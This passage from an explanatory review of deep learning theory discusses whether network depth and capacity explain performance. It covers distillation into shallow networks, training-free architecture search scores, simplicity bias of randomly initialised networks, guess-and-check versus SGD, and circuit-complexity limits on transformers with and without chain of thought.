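This doesn't make depth useless. Ba and Caruana didn't train the three-layer network on the ensemble's scores, and doing so might have improved that network too. The shallow networks never matched the ensemble, and they needed deep networks to learn from.

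### Photographs need more layers

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Ba and Caruana had to give the shallow network a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The shallow network was still about two percentage points less accurate than a single deep teacher, despite having about 30 times as many weights.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the experiment with a better teacher, an ensemble of 16 deep convolutional networks that was 93.8 per cent accurate. They also used an automatic search to choose the layer sizes and training settings of each student. The largest students, with 31.6 million weights each, reached these accuracies:

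| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No convolution, one hidden layer | 70.2% |
| No convolution, two hidden layers | 74.3% |
| No convolution, five hidden layers | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 92.6% |

A student with two convolutional layers and only a million weights scored 87.9 per cent, slightly better than the largest student with one convolutional layer. But scores barely improved beyond three layers. Students with four nearly matched the best single network that Urban and colleagues trained on labels, which had eight convolutional layers and scored 92.8 per cent. Students without convolution did worse with five hidden layers than with two.

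Successful imitation proves that the student can represent a good function. If imitation fails, the student may still be able to represent one that training didn't find, as happens with parity. Urban and colleagues tuned their students carefully to make it less likely that poor training explained the failures.

The students without convolution may have lacked the capacity to represent what the teachers had learned, because the number of weights was fixed. A fully connected layer can copy a convolutional one, but it needs separate weights for every position in the image.

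Comparing students with networks trained directly on labels gives a rough idea of how much training matters. Among networks with ten million weights, four convolutional layers beat one by 7.2 percentage points when both were trained on labels, and by 5.3 points when both imitated the ensemble. Better training targets thus removed about a quarter of the shallow network's disadvantage. The rest could be due to capacity or to training problems that imitation doesn't solve.

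### Choosing architectures by counting regions

If more regions make a network perform better, counting them should help engineers choose an architecture before training it. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021) tested this in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, using NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 image classifiers whose accuracies are known. They estimated the average number of regions in each network with random weights and compared it with the network's test accuracy after training.

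The Kendall correlation between region count and accuracy was 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means that in 75 per cent of pairs, the network with more regions was also more accurate. That is useful for a measurement that needs no training, but the correlation has less to do with generalisation than it seems to. In a follow-up, *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2021) found that the region count correlated more strongly with training accuracy than with test accuracy. They interpret the count as a sign of how well a network can fit its training data.

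Some of the correlation may come from the score being lower for defective networks. Each design in NAS-Bench-201 has six connections, each of one of five types, including "none", which blocks the signal. Almost three-quarters of the designs contain at least one "none". Chen and colleagues give an example in which a "none" connection lowers both the region count and the accuracy. A score could therefore rank the whole collection quite well but help little in choosing among good networks.

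Size is another likely explanation. Larger networks are often more accurate, and Hanin and Rolnick found that the region count of a random network depends mainly on its number of units. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared many training-free scores with a count of the weights and found that none was consistently better. Most of the scores, and the weight count, were much less reliable among the most accurate 5 per cent of networks.

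Li and colleagues didn't include the region count when they compared the networks each score would select, but a rough comparison is possible. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, choosing the network with the most weights gave 71.1 per cent accuracy. When Chen and colleagues used the region count to guide an automatic search of the same collection, the networks it found averaged 69.1 per cent. Adding their scores for trainability and generalisation raised the average to 70.4 per cent. The best network in the collection reaches 73.5 per cent. The search didn't examine every network, so its task was harder than picking the largest.

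Researchers usually estimate the number of regions by sending a batch of images through the network and counting the different activation patterns. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, point out that this count can't exceed the number of images. Nearly every realistic image has its own pattern, so almost all networks get the same score. Researchers avoid this problem by using tiny inputs, such as images of 3 by 3 pixels.

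Peng and colleagues instead record which images switch each unit on and count the different records. With five images and seven units, the usual count can't exceed five, but theirs can reach seven. Across 500 transformers, their score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with performance on language tasks, compared with 0.65 for the number of weights.

This is a modest improvement over counting weights. The new score measures how many units behave differently from one another instead of counting regions, so it tends to favour larger networks. It also became less accurate with more data. For 1,000 convolutional networks, the correlation fell from 0.93 with eight images to 0.65 with 128. If the score simply measured expressivity, we would expect more images to make it more reliable.

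*CoRA-NAS* (2026) concludes that no single training-free score reliably outperforms counts of weights or arithmetic operations, whether the candidate networks differ in structure or in size.

### Does depth mainly make training easier?

Ba and Caruana suspected that deep networks do well partly because they suit current training methods, and that depth may make learning easier without always being essential. The TIMIT results support this, because the shallow networks could represent better functions than the ones they learned from labels.

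But adding layers can also make training harder. Chen and colleagues note that a plain stack of convolutional layers such as VGG is much harder to train than a network with skip connections, even when the plain stack has more weights. They measure this difficulty with the neural tangent kernel, which determines how fast each part of the error shrinks in very wide networks. The learning rate can't be much higher than the fastest part allows. If κ is the ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest, the slowest part of the error shrinks after t steps by a factor of roughly

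$$e^{-2t/\kappa}$$

Halving the slowest part takes about 35 steps when κ is 100 and about 3,500 when κ is 10,000. In NAS-Bench-201, choosing networks with a low κ favoured skip connections and shallower designs, while choosing those with many regions favoured deeper ones. In the first study, the correlation with test accuracy was −0.42 for κ and 0.5 for the region count. These are similar in strength, so they don't favour the optimisation view over the capacity view.

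Experiments with skip connections don't easily separate the two explanations either. In tiny random networks, Joyce and Verschelde found that adding skip connections also raised the number of regions. Each layer of the folding networks contains a unit that passes a running total forward, which Milkert and colleagues compare to a skip connection, so some of the improvement on x³ could have come from easier training rather than from the number of regions.

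Easier optimisation is a good explanation when a network can't reach a low training error, but it doesn't explain differences between networks that all fit their training data. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, for instance, did far better on new photographs than their network with one hidden layer, although both fitted the training set perfectly. Ba and Caruana saw a similar problem on TIMIT, where shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they became as accurate as deeper ones.

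## If capacity does not select the solution, what does?

A network usually learns a fairly simple function out of the many that fit its training data, partly because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Gradient descent also makes some solutions more likely than others. Neither effect would help the network perform well if real data had no structure. Researchers mostly accept that all three factors matter, but they disagree about how much each contributes.

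### A string of 128 answers

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the preference in the architecture. Each setting of a network's weights computes a function. The researchers asked how often each function turns up across settings, whereas capacity depends only on which functions turn up at least once.

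The main example is a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. If random weights produced them all equally often, the same function would practically never appear twice.

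In fact, some functions came up again and again in samples of up to ten billion networks. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed Zipf's law:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of 1.1 per cent, and the million most common functions account for 16 per cent of all random networks. The probability falls by a factor of about 10³⁹ from the most common function to the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples can reveal only about the top eight orders of magnitude.

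The common functions were all simple, in the sense that their strings of answers compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a result from algorithmic information theory. If the rule that turns weights into functions is itself simple, and K(f) is the complexity of a function f, then

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b don't depend on f. The result doesn't prove that networks are biased, but it does say that any function with a high probability must be simple.

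A crude calculation shows how such a bias can arise. The outputs of ReLU units are never negative, so if the 40 output weights and the output bias are all negative, the network outputs "no" for all 128 inputs, whatever its other weights are. When positive and negative weights are equally likely, this happens once in 2⁴¹ networks. That alone makes the constant function about 10²⁶ times as likely as it would be if all functions were equally likely. Producing a complicated string of outputs constrains many more of the weights.

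Suppose we train on 64 of the 128 inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, one for each way of filling in the other 64 answers. If we chose uniformly at random among those functions, we would get half of the unseen answers right on average. Choosing uniformly among the weights that fit would instead favour simple functions, so we would do better whenever the target is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent does something close to this. They accept that stochastic gradient descent may itself improve generalisation a little, but don't think it is the main cause.

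### Turning the bias down

This explanation was hard to test because nobody could much change a ReLU network's bias towards simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found a way to change the bias using tanh units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs. They used ten layers of 40 units and varied the standard deviation of the starting weights. When it is 1, random networks are about as biased towards simple functions as ReLU networks are. When it is 8, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs, and complicated functions become much more common.

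Both kinds of network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks were much more accurate on the other 64 inputs. On very complicated targets, both kinds did poorly. A learner that picked at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

Even the weakly biased networks strongly favored simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). When a is 1, the two effects cancel, and simple and complicated functions are about equally likely overall. When a is 0.8, functions of complexity 100 are together 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity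 50.

The training data then eliminate most functions. For example, a function that is wrong on an eighth of all inputs has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues combined these chances with the probabilities from random networks to predict how complicated the trained networks' functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network, although they used no information about gradient descent. Leaving out gradient descent matters because the scale of the starting weights also affects how training proceeds, so the accuracy comparison alone couldn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

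A very different bias may not work as well. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) proves that efficient learning requires a distribution resembling Zipf's law. Some error on new data is unavoidable if the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, and the learner underfits many targets if they fall faster.

### What gradient descent prefers

Other theorists look for the preference in the training procedure. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several such results. The best known, by Soudry and colleagues, concerns linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and classify by the sign of the total. If one set of weights classifies every training example correctly, infinitely many others do too. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in that case, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the classifier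 with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

Two examples show how this happens. Suppose the input (2, 0) has label 1, the input (0, −1) has label −1, and the model has no bias term. Multiplying each output by its label gives scores of 2w₁ and w₂, and a positive score means a correct answer. The logistic loss of an example with score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)), and the size of its gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s).

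At the start, both scores are zero, so the first step goes in the direction (2, 1). A classifier pointing that way has the first example 1.79 from its boundary and the second only 0.45. But the first example's score grows faster, so its pull soon weakens. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then after a long time

$$w_1\approx\tfrac12\ln(4t),\qquad w_2\approx\ln t$$

The direction of the weights therefore approaches (1, 2), which puts both examples 0.89 from the boundary. Any other direction leaves at least one example closer. But convergence is very slow. At t = 1,000,000, w₂ is still only 1.8 times w₁.

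With the squared loss, a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero ends up with the smallest weights that fit the data, as in the double-descent example, because each step can only add multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5, the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 2, so training ends at (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) fit equally well, but gradient descent can't reach them from zero.

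A preference for low rank appears in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and simply multiply their inputs by L matrices in turn. If the layers are wide enough, adding more of them doesn't enlarge the set of functions the network can compute, because the product of the matrices is always a single matrix A. But the layers do change how large the weights must be. According to a theorem that Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, restate, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

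$$L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$$

The σ's are the singular values of A, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in each of several perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of directions in which the stretch isn't zero. Here is the sum for two matrices:

| Layers | Rank 1, stretch of 3 | Rank 2, stretches of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 20.0 |

Weight decay therefore favours the rank-2 matrix in a two-layer network and the rank-1 matrix in a ten-layer network. The extra layers change which solution it favours without adding any capacity. Ledent and colleagues cite work showing that, under specific conditions, networks with activation functions also develop low-rank layers.

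A preference for small weights can be a preference for simple functions. In a simplified network with discrete weights, Mingard shows that the smallest weights that compute a yes-or-no function correspond to its shortest formula written as AND clauses joined by OR. Weight decay then penalises long formulas, and it improved generalisation significantly. The parity of seven bits needs 64 clauses of seven inputs each, so it is penalised heavily.

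### Guess and check

We can find out how much gradient descent contributes by removing it. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested a method they call guess and check, which draws random weights until it finds a set that fits the training data.

Guessing weights at random until a network fits its training data works only with very little data, because random guesses match 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights. They confirmed that this network could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks generalised about as well as ones trained by SGD.

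Chiang and colleagues concluded that weights that generalise well take up more of the weight space than weights that don't, which is called the volume hypothesis. But they compared SGD-trained networks with guessed networks that had similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In slides for a talk on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

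Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the starting weights used by Chiang and colleagues, who drew each one uniformly from −1 to 1, an unusually large range for this kind of network. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, fitting 2,000 networks with each method.

| How the solution was chosen | Test accuracy |
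|---|---|
| Evenly among all labellings that fit | 50% (expected) |
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check. If we double every weight in one layer of this network, the scores for both digits double, so the same digit still has the higher score. But scale strongly affects SGD. Large weights give large scores, and once an example is correct by a score difference of 20, its effect on the weight updates is about two billionths of the maximum. Training then practically stops, leaving the decision boundary close to the training images.

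By these figures, the architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance, and SGD with sensible starting weights removes almost four-fifths of the errors that remain. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks already found by guess-and-check, and SGD improved nearly all of them.

Making the networks wider helped SGD but left the accuracy of guess and check about the same. Making them deeper hurt guess and check, and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their experiments used only two-class tasks with a few dozen images at most, so they don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

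In one experiment, the narrowest network fitted all 400 of its training images and generalised much better than it had after training on only a few. It could therefore represent a good solution all along, but SGD did not find one with so little data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize (2025)* proposes an explanation based on the volume that solutions occupy in parameter space. With a small training set, the largest solutions are often not the best ones, and adding data changes which solutions are large.

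### After the reply

A more recent experiment suggests that the advantage of gradient descent depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a 2026 conference paper, studied networks with binary weights. It used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. As the training set grew, random sampling caught up with gradient-based training. This could explain why experiments with only a few images favour gradient descent, though networks with binary weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

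*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a model multiplies smaller matrices together to reconstruct a matrix from limited measurements. It proves that as the model gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than chance, while gradient descent continues to generalise. Guess and check improves with depth, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers. The effect of depth on random solutions therefore seems to depend on the task and the type of network.

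The choice of architecture matters. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues still hold with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. It concludes that what matters is how the weights determine the function, and that looking for the explanation in the loss landscape is misleading. But its claim that all networks with random weights compute simple functions is too strong, because the tanh networks with large weights often didn't.

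### Why guessing can work

Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that guess and check can generalise in ordinary deep ReLU networks. They assume that a small network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. Without using this information, the learner takes a much larger network, of width W and depth D, and picks uniformly at random from all the weights that fit the data.

The proof works by comparing volumes. We can hide the small network inside the large one by using w units in each layer and making them ignore the others. This constrains about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total, and leaves the rest free. If each constrained weight has to be accurate to one part in q, the networks that contain the small one make up roughly q^(−wWD) of the whole weight space. That is a tiny fraction, but networks with a high test error become rare even faster as data accumulate. One with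 a test error above ε fits n examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn). The bad networks are therefore negligible, except with probability δ, once

$$\varepsilon\;\gtrsim\;\frac{wWD\ln q+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Suppose the large network has ten layers of 100 units, the small one is five units wide, and q is 1,000. By this rough formula, about 350,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10 per cent. If the formula had to count all of the large network's 100,000 or so weights, we would need about 7 million examples. The actual theorem adds constants, and its ln q term can grow with the depth of the small network.

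The result shows that a large network can generalise even if the optimiser is not biased towards particular solutions. But the guarantee gets weaker as the network gets wider, so it can't explain why width helps SGD. The guarantee is also weak when some labels are wrong. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of the order of that share times the width W, ignoring logarithms. With 100 units per layer and 1 per cent of the labels wrong, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing.

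### Fixed features and learned ones

The last layer of a network combines the outputs of the layer before it, known as features. In some very wide networks, each weight moves so little during training that the features stay close to their random starting values. Training then behaves like a kernel method, which only learns how to combine fixed features. In most practical networks, training changes the features too.

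A learner that can discover which inputs matter can need far fewer examples than one with fixed features. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of two of them. A learner with fixed features could use all 4,950 possible products of two inputs. If it fits 495 examples with the smallest possible weights, the weight on the right product will on average be only a tenth of the correct value, because the fit spreads weight over the other products too. Yet just 25 examples almost always rule out every pair but the right one. The same advantage lets networks learn staircase functions from far fewer examples than kernel methods need.

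Kernel methods don't learn features, yet they generalise well on many tasks. Mingard and colleagues point out in the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that these methods can memorise random data and still reach a low error on CIFAR-10. Learned features therefore can't be the only reason models with enormous capacity generalise. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why such models generalise at all from why some do better than others, and they address only the first question. They concede in the preprint that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves performance.

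That omission is important because, for anyone choosing an architecture, the large difference in test accuracy between Zhang and colleagues' Inception and fully connected networks matters more than the fact that both beat chance.

According to Mingard's thesis, optimisers in wide networks behave approximately as if they were sampling from the functions that fit, with simpler ones more likely, and feature learning begins where this approximation fails. So the random-sampling account, in which gradient descent adds little, is probably most accurate for networks whose features barely change, and less so for the ones people use. Ledent and colleagues cite evidence that moderately large networks do at least as well as those in the fixed-kernel regime. The matter isn't settled, though, because the thesis also lists a 2025 workshop paper, by Göring, Mingard and others, whose title describes feature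 learning as "decoupled from generalization" in high-capacity networks.

### What the data contribute

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. If we average over all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven inputs, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen answers right. Networks strongly biased toward simple functions do better than this on simple targets and worse, on average, on the others.

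Mingard and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training fully connected networks on 1,000 images, first with correct labels and then with 25 or 50 per cent of the labels corrupted. With correct labels, the networks that were more biased towards simple functions did significantly better on new images. Their advantage shrank as more labels were corrupted. The architecture and its bias were the same throughout, so the change must have come from the data. With entirely random labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, no preference among functions can help.

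Mingard and colleagues suggest that if networks favour simple functions and do well on many scientific problems, the functions in those problems are probably simple too. That seems reasonable, but "simple" has to mean something more specific than easy to describe, because parity has a very short description and is still hard for gradient descent to learn. The compression measure is only a stand-in for the length of the shortest description, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say that nobody knows which measure best captures the regularity of real data.

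### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues (2026) predict a scientific theory of deep learning, and expect the explanation to come from the training process and its interaction with the data. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It would predict average behaviour, such as how the error falls during training, rather than prove what could happen in the worst case. Researchers can record every weight and gradient in a network, so Simon and colleagues see the main obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information.

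Their evidence includes exactly solvable models, such as deep linear networks, and simpler descriptions that hold in the limit of infinite width or depth. They also point to regular relationships between a model's size and its error, rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, and similarities between the internal representations that different networks learn. Most of this evidence has little to do with capacity. For example, a deep linear network can represent only linear functions, but its learning process is complicated enough to be worth studying.

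*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted online, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew. The main exception is the rules for adjusting training settings, and the reviewer says experiments or toy models could have produced those too. The reviewer also says the theory would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned.

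In the discussion below the review, a commenter argues that the theory's difficulty in explaining the largest language models is a sign that the real complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replies that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The experiments with seven inputs support the reviewer on this point. Networks with different biases generalised differently on the same target, which a theory of data alone could not explain. The target also mattered, since networks with the same bias did well on simple targets and badly on complicated ones.

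### Does this replace capacity or refine it?

The bias of random networks, like their capacity, is a property of the architecture. In that sense, the work of Valle Pérez and colleagues refines the idea that architecture explains performance. But knowing the capacity alone is not enough to work out the bias.

The models y = wx and y = w³x both describe a straight line through the origin, and both can represent every slope, so they have exactly the same capacity. If w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope is between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time in the first model and about 36 per cent of the time in the second. Training can also give different results. If w starts at 0, gradient descent on the first model moves w towards the value that best fits the data, but on the second it never changes w, because the derivative of w³ at zero is zero.

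*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports an experiment that limits capacity directly. It used 100 of the 128 inputs for training and discarded every function above a chosen complexity. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the data. Raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a learner with no preference among functions, as classical theory predicts. The error of the strongly biased network barely changed, because it rarely used the extra capacity.

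Gradient descent is harder to explain this way. When Peleg and Hein rescaled the starting weights of their LeNet, its accuracy after training with SGD rose from 83.6 to 96.3 per cent, even though the rescaling changed neither the set of classifiers the network could represent nor the probability that random weights would produce each one.

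## When does limited capacity hold performance back?

Limited capacity holds a network back when no setting of its weights comes close to the target function. The network then can't fit even its training data, however long it trains. This happens in a specially designed small network and, under certain assumptions, in transformers that have to answer immediately. In ordinary networks, it is much harder to tell whether the problem is too little capacity or a failure of training.

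### A network that can compute only a few sums

In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) built a network whose expressive capacity they could work out exactly. The tasks use arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 96 + 3 = 2. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as points x₁ and x₂ on a circle, a/97 and b/97 of the way round. Multiplying these points as complex numbers adds their angles, so x₁x₂ is the point for a + b.

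Each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to a fixed power k, an example of what mathematicians call a holomorphic function. For k = 2, a unit computes

$$(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^2=w_1^2\,x_1^2+2w_1w_2\,x_1x_2+w_2^2\,x_2^2$$

The three products on the right are the points for 2a, a + b and 2b. Adding units changes only the amount of each product in the output, so a network of any width can compute these three sums but not a + 2b, which needs a third power. In general, for small whole numbers m and n, the network can compute ma + nb only if m + n = k.

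Kam and colleagues trained networks with 128 hidden units on 40 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. They combined 39 tasks with five values of k and three random starts, for a total of 585 runs. In 510 of these, the network couldn't represent the task, and training accuracy never rose above the chance level of about 1 per cent. The network could represent the task in the other 75 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The remaining run succeeded after they trained the network for longer and limited the size of its gradients.

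The successful networks also did well on new pairs almost as soon as they had fitted the training pairs. With k = 6, the output depends on only seven coefficients, and about 3,760 examples fully determine them. The classical account of generalisation works well here because the family is small and happens to contain the target.

The tasks themselves were possible. An ordinary ReLU network with 256 hidden units memorised the training data for all 39. It then grokked the hardest ones, reaching high accuracy on new pairs 3,700 to 7,500 steps later.

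When Kam and colleagues also let the special network learn its own encoding of the numbers, it learned every task except the product ab. Each of the k + 1 terms in the network's output is a function of a times a function of b. Tasks such as a² + b² require only one such term, because the point for a² + b² is the product of the points for a² and b². The task ab requires 97 terms. With k = 6, the network has only seven, so its mean squared error can't fall below 1 − 7/97, or about 0.93.

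Another experiment is less conclusive. Kam and colleagues passed the inputs of a ReLU network through a narrow layer and trained the network to add modulo 97.

| Width of the narrow layer | Result | Typical delay before generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | failed on the training data | |
| 4 or 8 | memorised, but did not generalise in 50,000 steps | |
| 16 | generalised | 15,000 steps |
| 32 | generalised | 7,250 steps |
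| 128 | generalised | 5,250 steps |

They attribute the failures at widths 1 and 2 to a lack of capacity, but a width of 1 is enough in principle. The narrow layer could pass on a + b, a whole number from 0 to 192, and a hidden layer of 192 ReLU units could then change the slope of the output at these values to give the right remainder. If the hidden layer was as wide as in their other ReLU runs, the network could represent the task, and training failed to find the solution.

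### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every position with weighted averages of information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input adds parallel work but no successive steps.

That could be a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, someone reads out a long list of swaps, and we want to know the final order. The obvious method is to apply the swaps one at a time. A faster method combines consecutive swaps in pairs, then combines the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

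Theorists study this by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. *LED* (2026), a paper about another kind of language model, gives the standard definitions. In each class below, the size grows no faster than a power of the input length n.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
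| AC⁰ | fixed | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT |
| TC⁰ | fixed | the same, plus gates that output the majority of their inputs |
| NC¹ | grows as log n | AND and OR with few inputs, NOT |

Each class contains the one above it. NC¹ contains the cup puzzle, because the pairwise method needs only about log n rounds.

A transformer that answers in one pass can compute only functions in AC⁰ if it stores its internal values with a fixed number of digits, and only functions in TC⁰ if the number of digits can grow with the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that this holds even for very wide transformers. Extra width adds room for intermediate values, but it doesn't add successive steps.

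### Why written steps help

A language model can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. In the cup puzzle, it could write down the new order after each swap. At each step, the model then only has to apply one swap to the previous order, and the written text serves as memory.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that writes t intermediate steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They also proved upper limits on what a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps.

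| Number of written steps | For n = 1,000 | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing outside TC⁰ |
| about log n | 10 | nothing outside L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| about n | 1,000 | anything a finite-state machine can, including the cup puzzle |
| any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | with all such powers together, exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

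According to *LED*, later work shows that a transformer taking only about log n steps still can't go beyond TC⁰. With about n² steps, it can work out whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

The constructions use an idealised transformer. Each attention unit attends equally to the positions it selects and not at all to the others, and Merrill and Sabharwal slightly generalise how the network rescales its internal values. The weights in the constructions are also set by hand, so the results show what the transformer can represent but not whether training would find those weights.

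### Which limits are proved?

One-pass transformers are provably limited to AC⁰ with fixed precision and to TC⁰ with growing precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that combining rearrangements of five objects lies outside AC⁰, so no one-pass transformer with fixed precision can solve the cup puzzle for lists of every length. With growing precision, the TC⁰ limit rules out a solution only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which is widely believed but unproven. Likewise, it rules out solving the one-way-street problem in one pass only if TC⁰ doesn't contain all of a larger class called NL.

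The major results of 2026 in complexity theory don't appear to have settled these assumptions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science by an unreleased OpenAI model, and none of their titles mentions separating TC⁰ from NC¹. One result, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *Open No More*, shows that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do with logarithmic memory, but it doesn't settle whether L equals NL. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *VP ≠ VNP*.

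Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that about n written steps can't handle every context-free language, a family that includes nested brackets, unless computers can parse all such languages in roughly n² time. The best known parsing methods take about n^ω time, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved that ω is exactly 9/4, which would mean these methods take about n^2.25 time. However, a limit on multiplying matrices doesn't rule out a faster way to parse.

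The limits on one-pass transformers rest on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and such conjectures can turn out to be false. Many hardness results relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October. Fortnow (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the conclusions drawn from the hypothesis could still be true, but they have lost that support. The limits on one-pass transformers would lose theirs in the same way if someone proved that TC⁰ equals NC¹.

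The conjecture concerns lists of unlimited length. If each round of merging took two layers, a 32-layer transformer could complete 16 rounds, enough for 65,536 swaps. So even if the conjecture is true, the theorem doesn't explain why a real model would fail to track the cups after 50 swaps.

Written steps may also expand what transformers can represent more than what they can learn. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a theorem by Kraus and others that, under their model of learning, transformers trained on short inputs can learn to handle longer ones only for tasks in TC⁰, even with written steps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer could represent a solution to the cup puzzle with written steps and still fail on lists longer than those it trained on.

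### Parity needs fragile weights

Parity shows that a function can be within a transformer's capacity and still be hard to learn. TC⁰ contains parity, and researchers have built one-pass transformers that compute it. But such solutions are hard to find through training, and networks that learn parity on short strings usually fail on longer ones.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs.

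| Function of 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Share of the bits |
|---|---|---|
| parity of all the bits | 100 | 1 |
| majority | about 8 | 0.08 |
| first bit | 1 | 0.01 |

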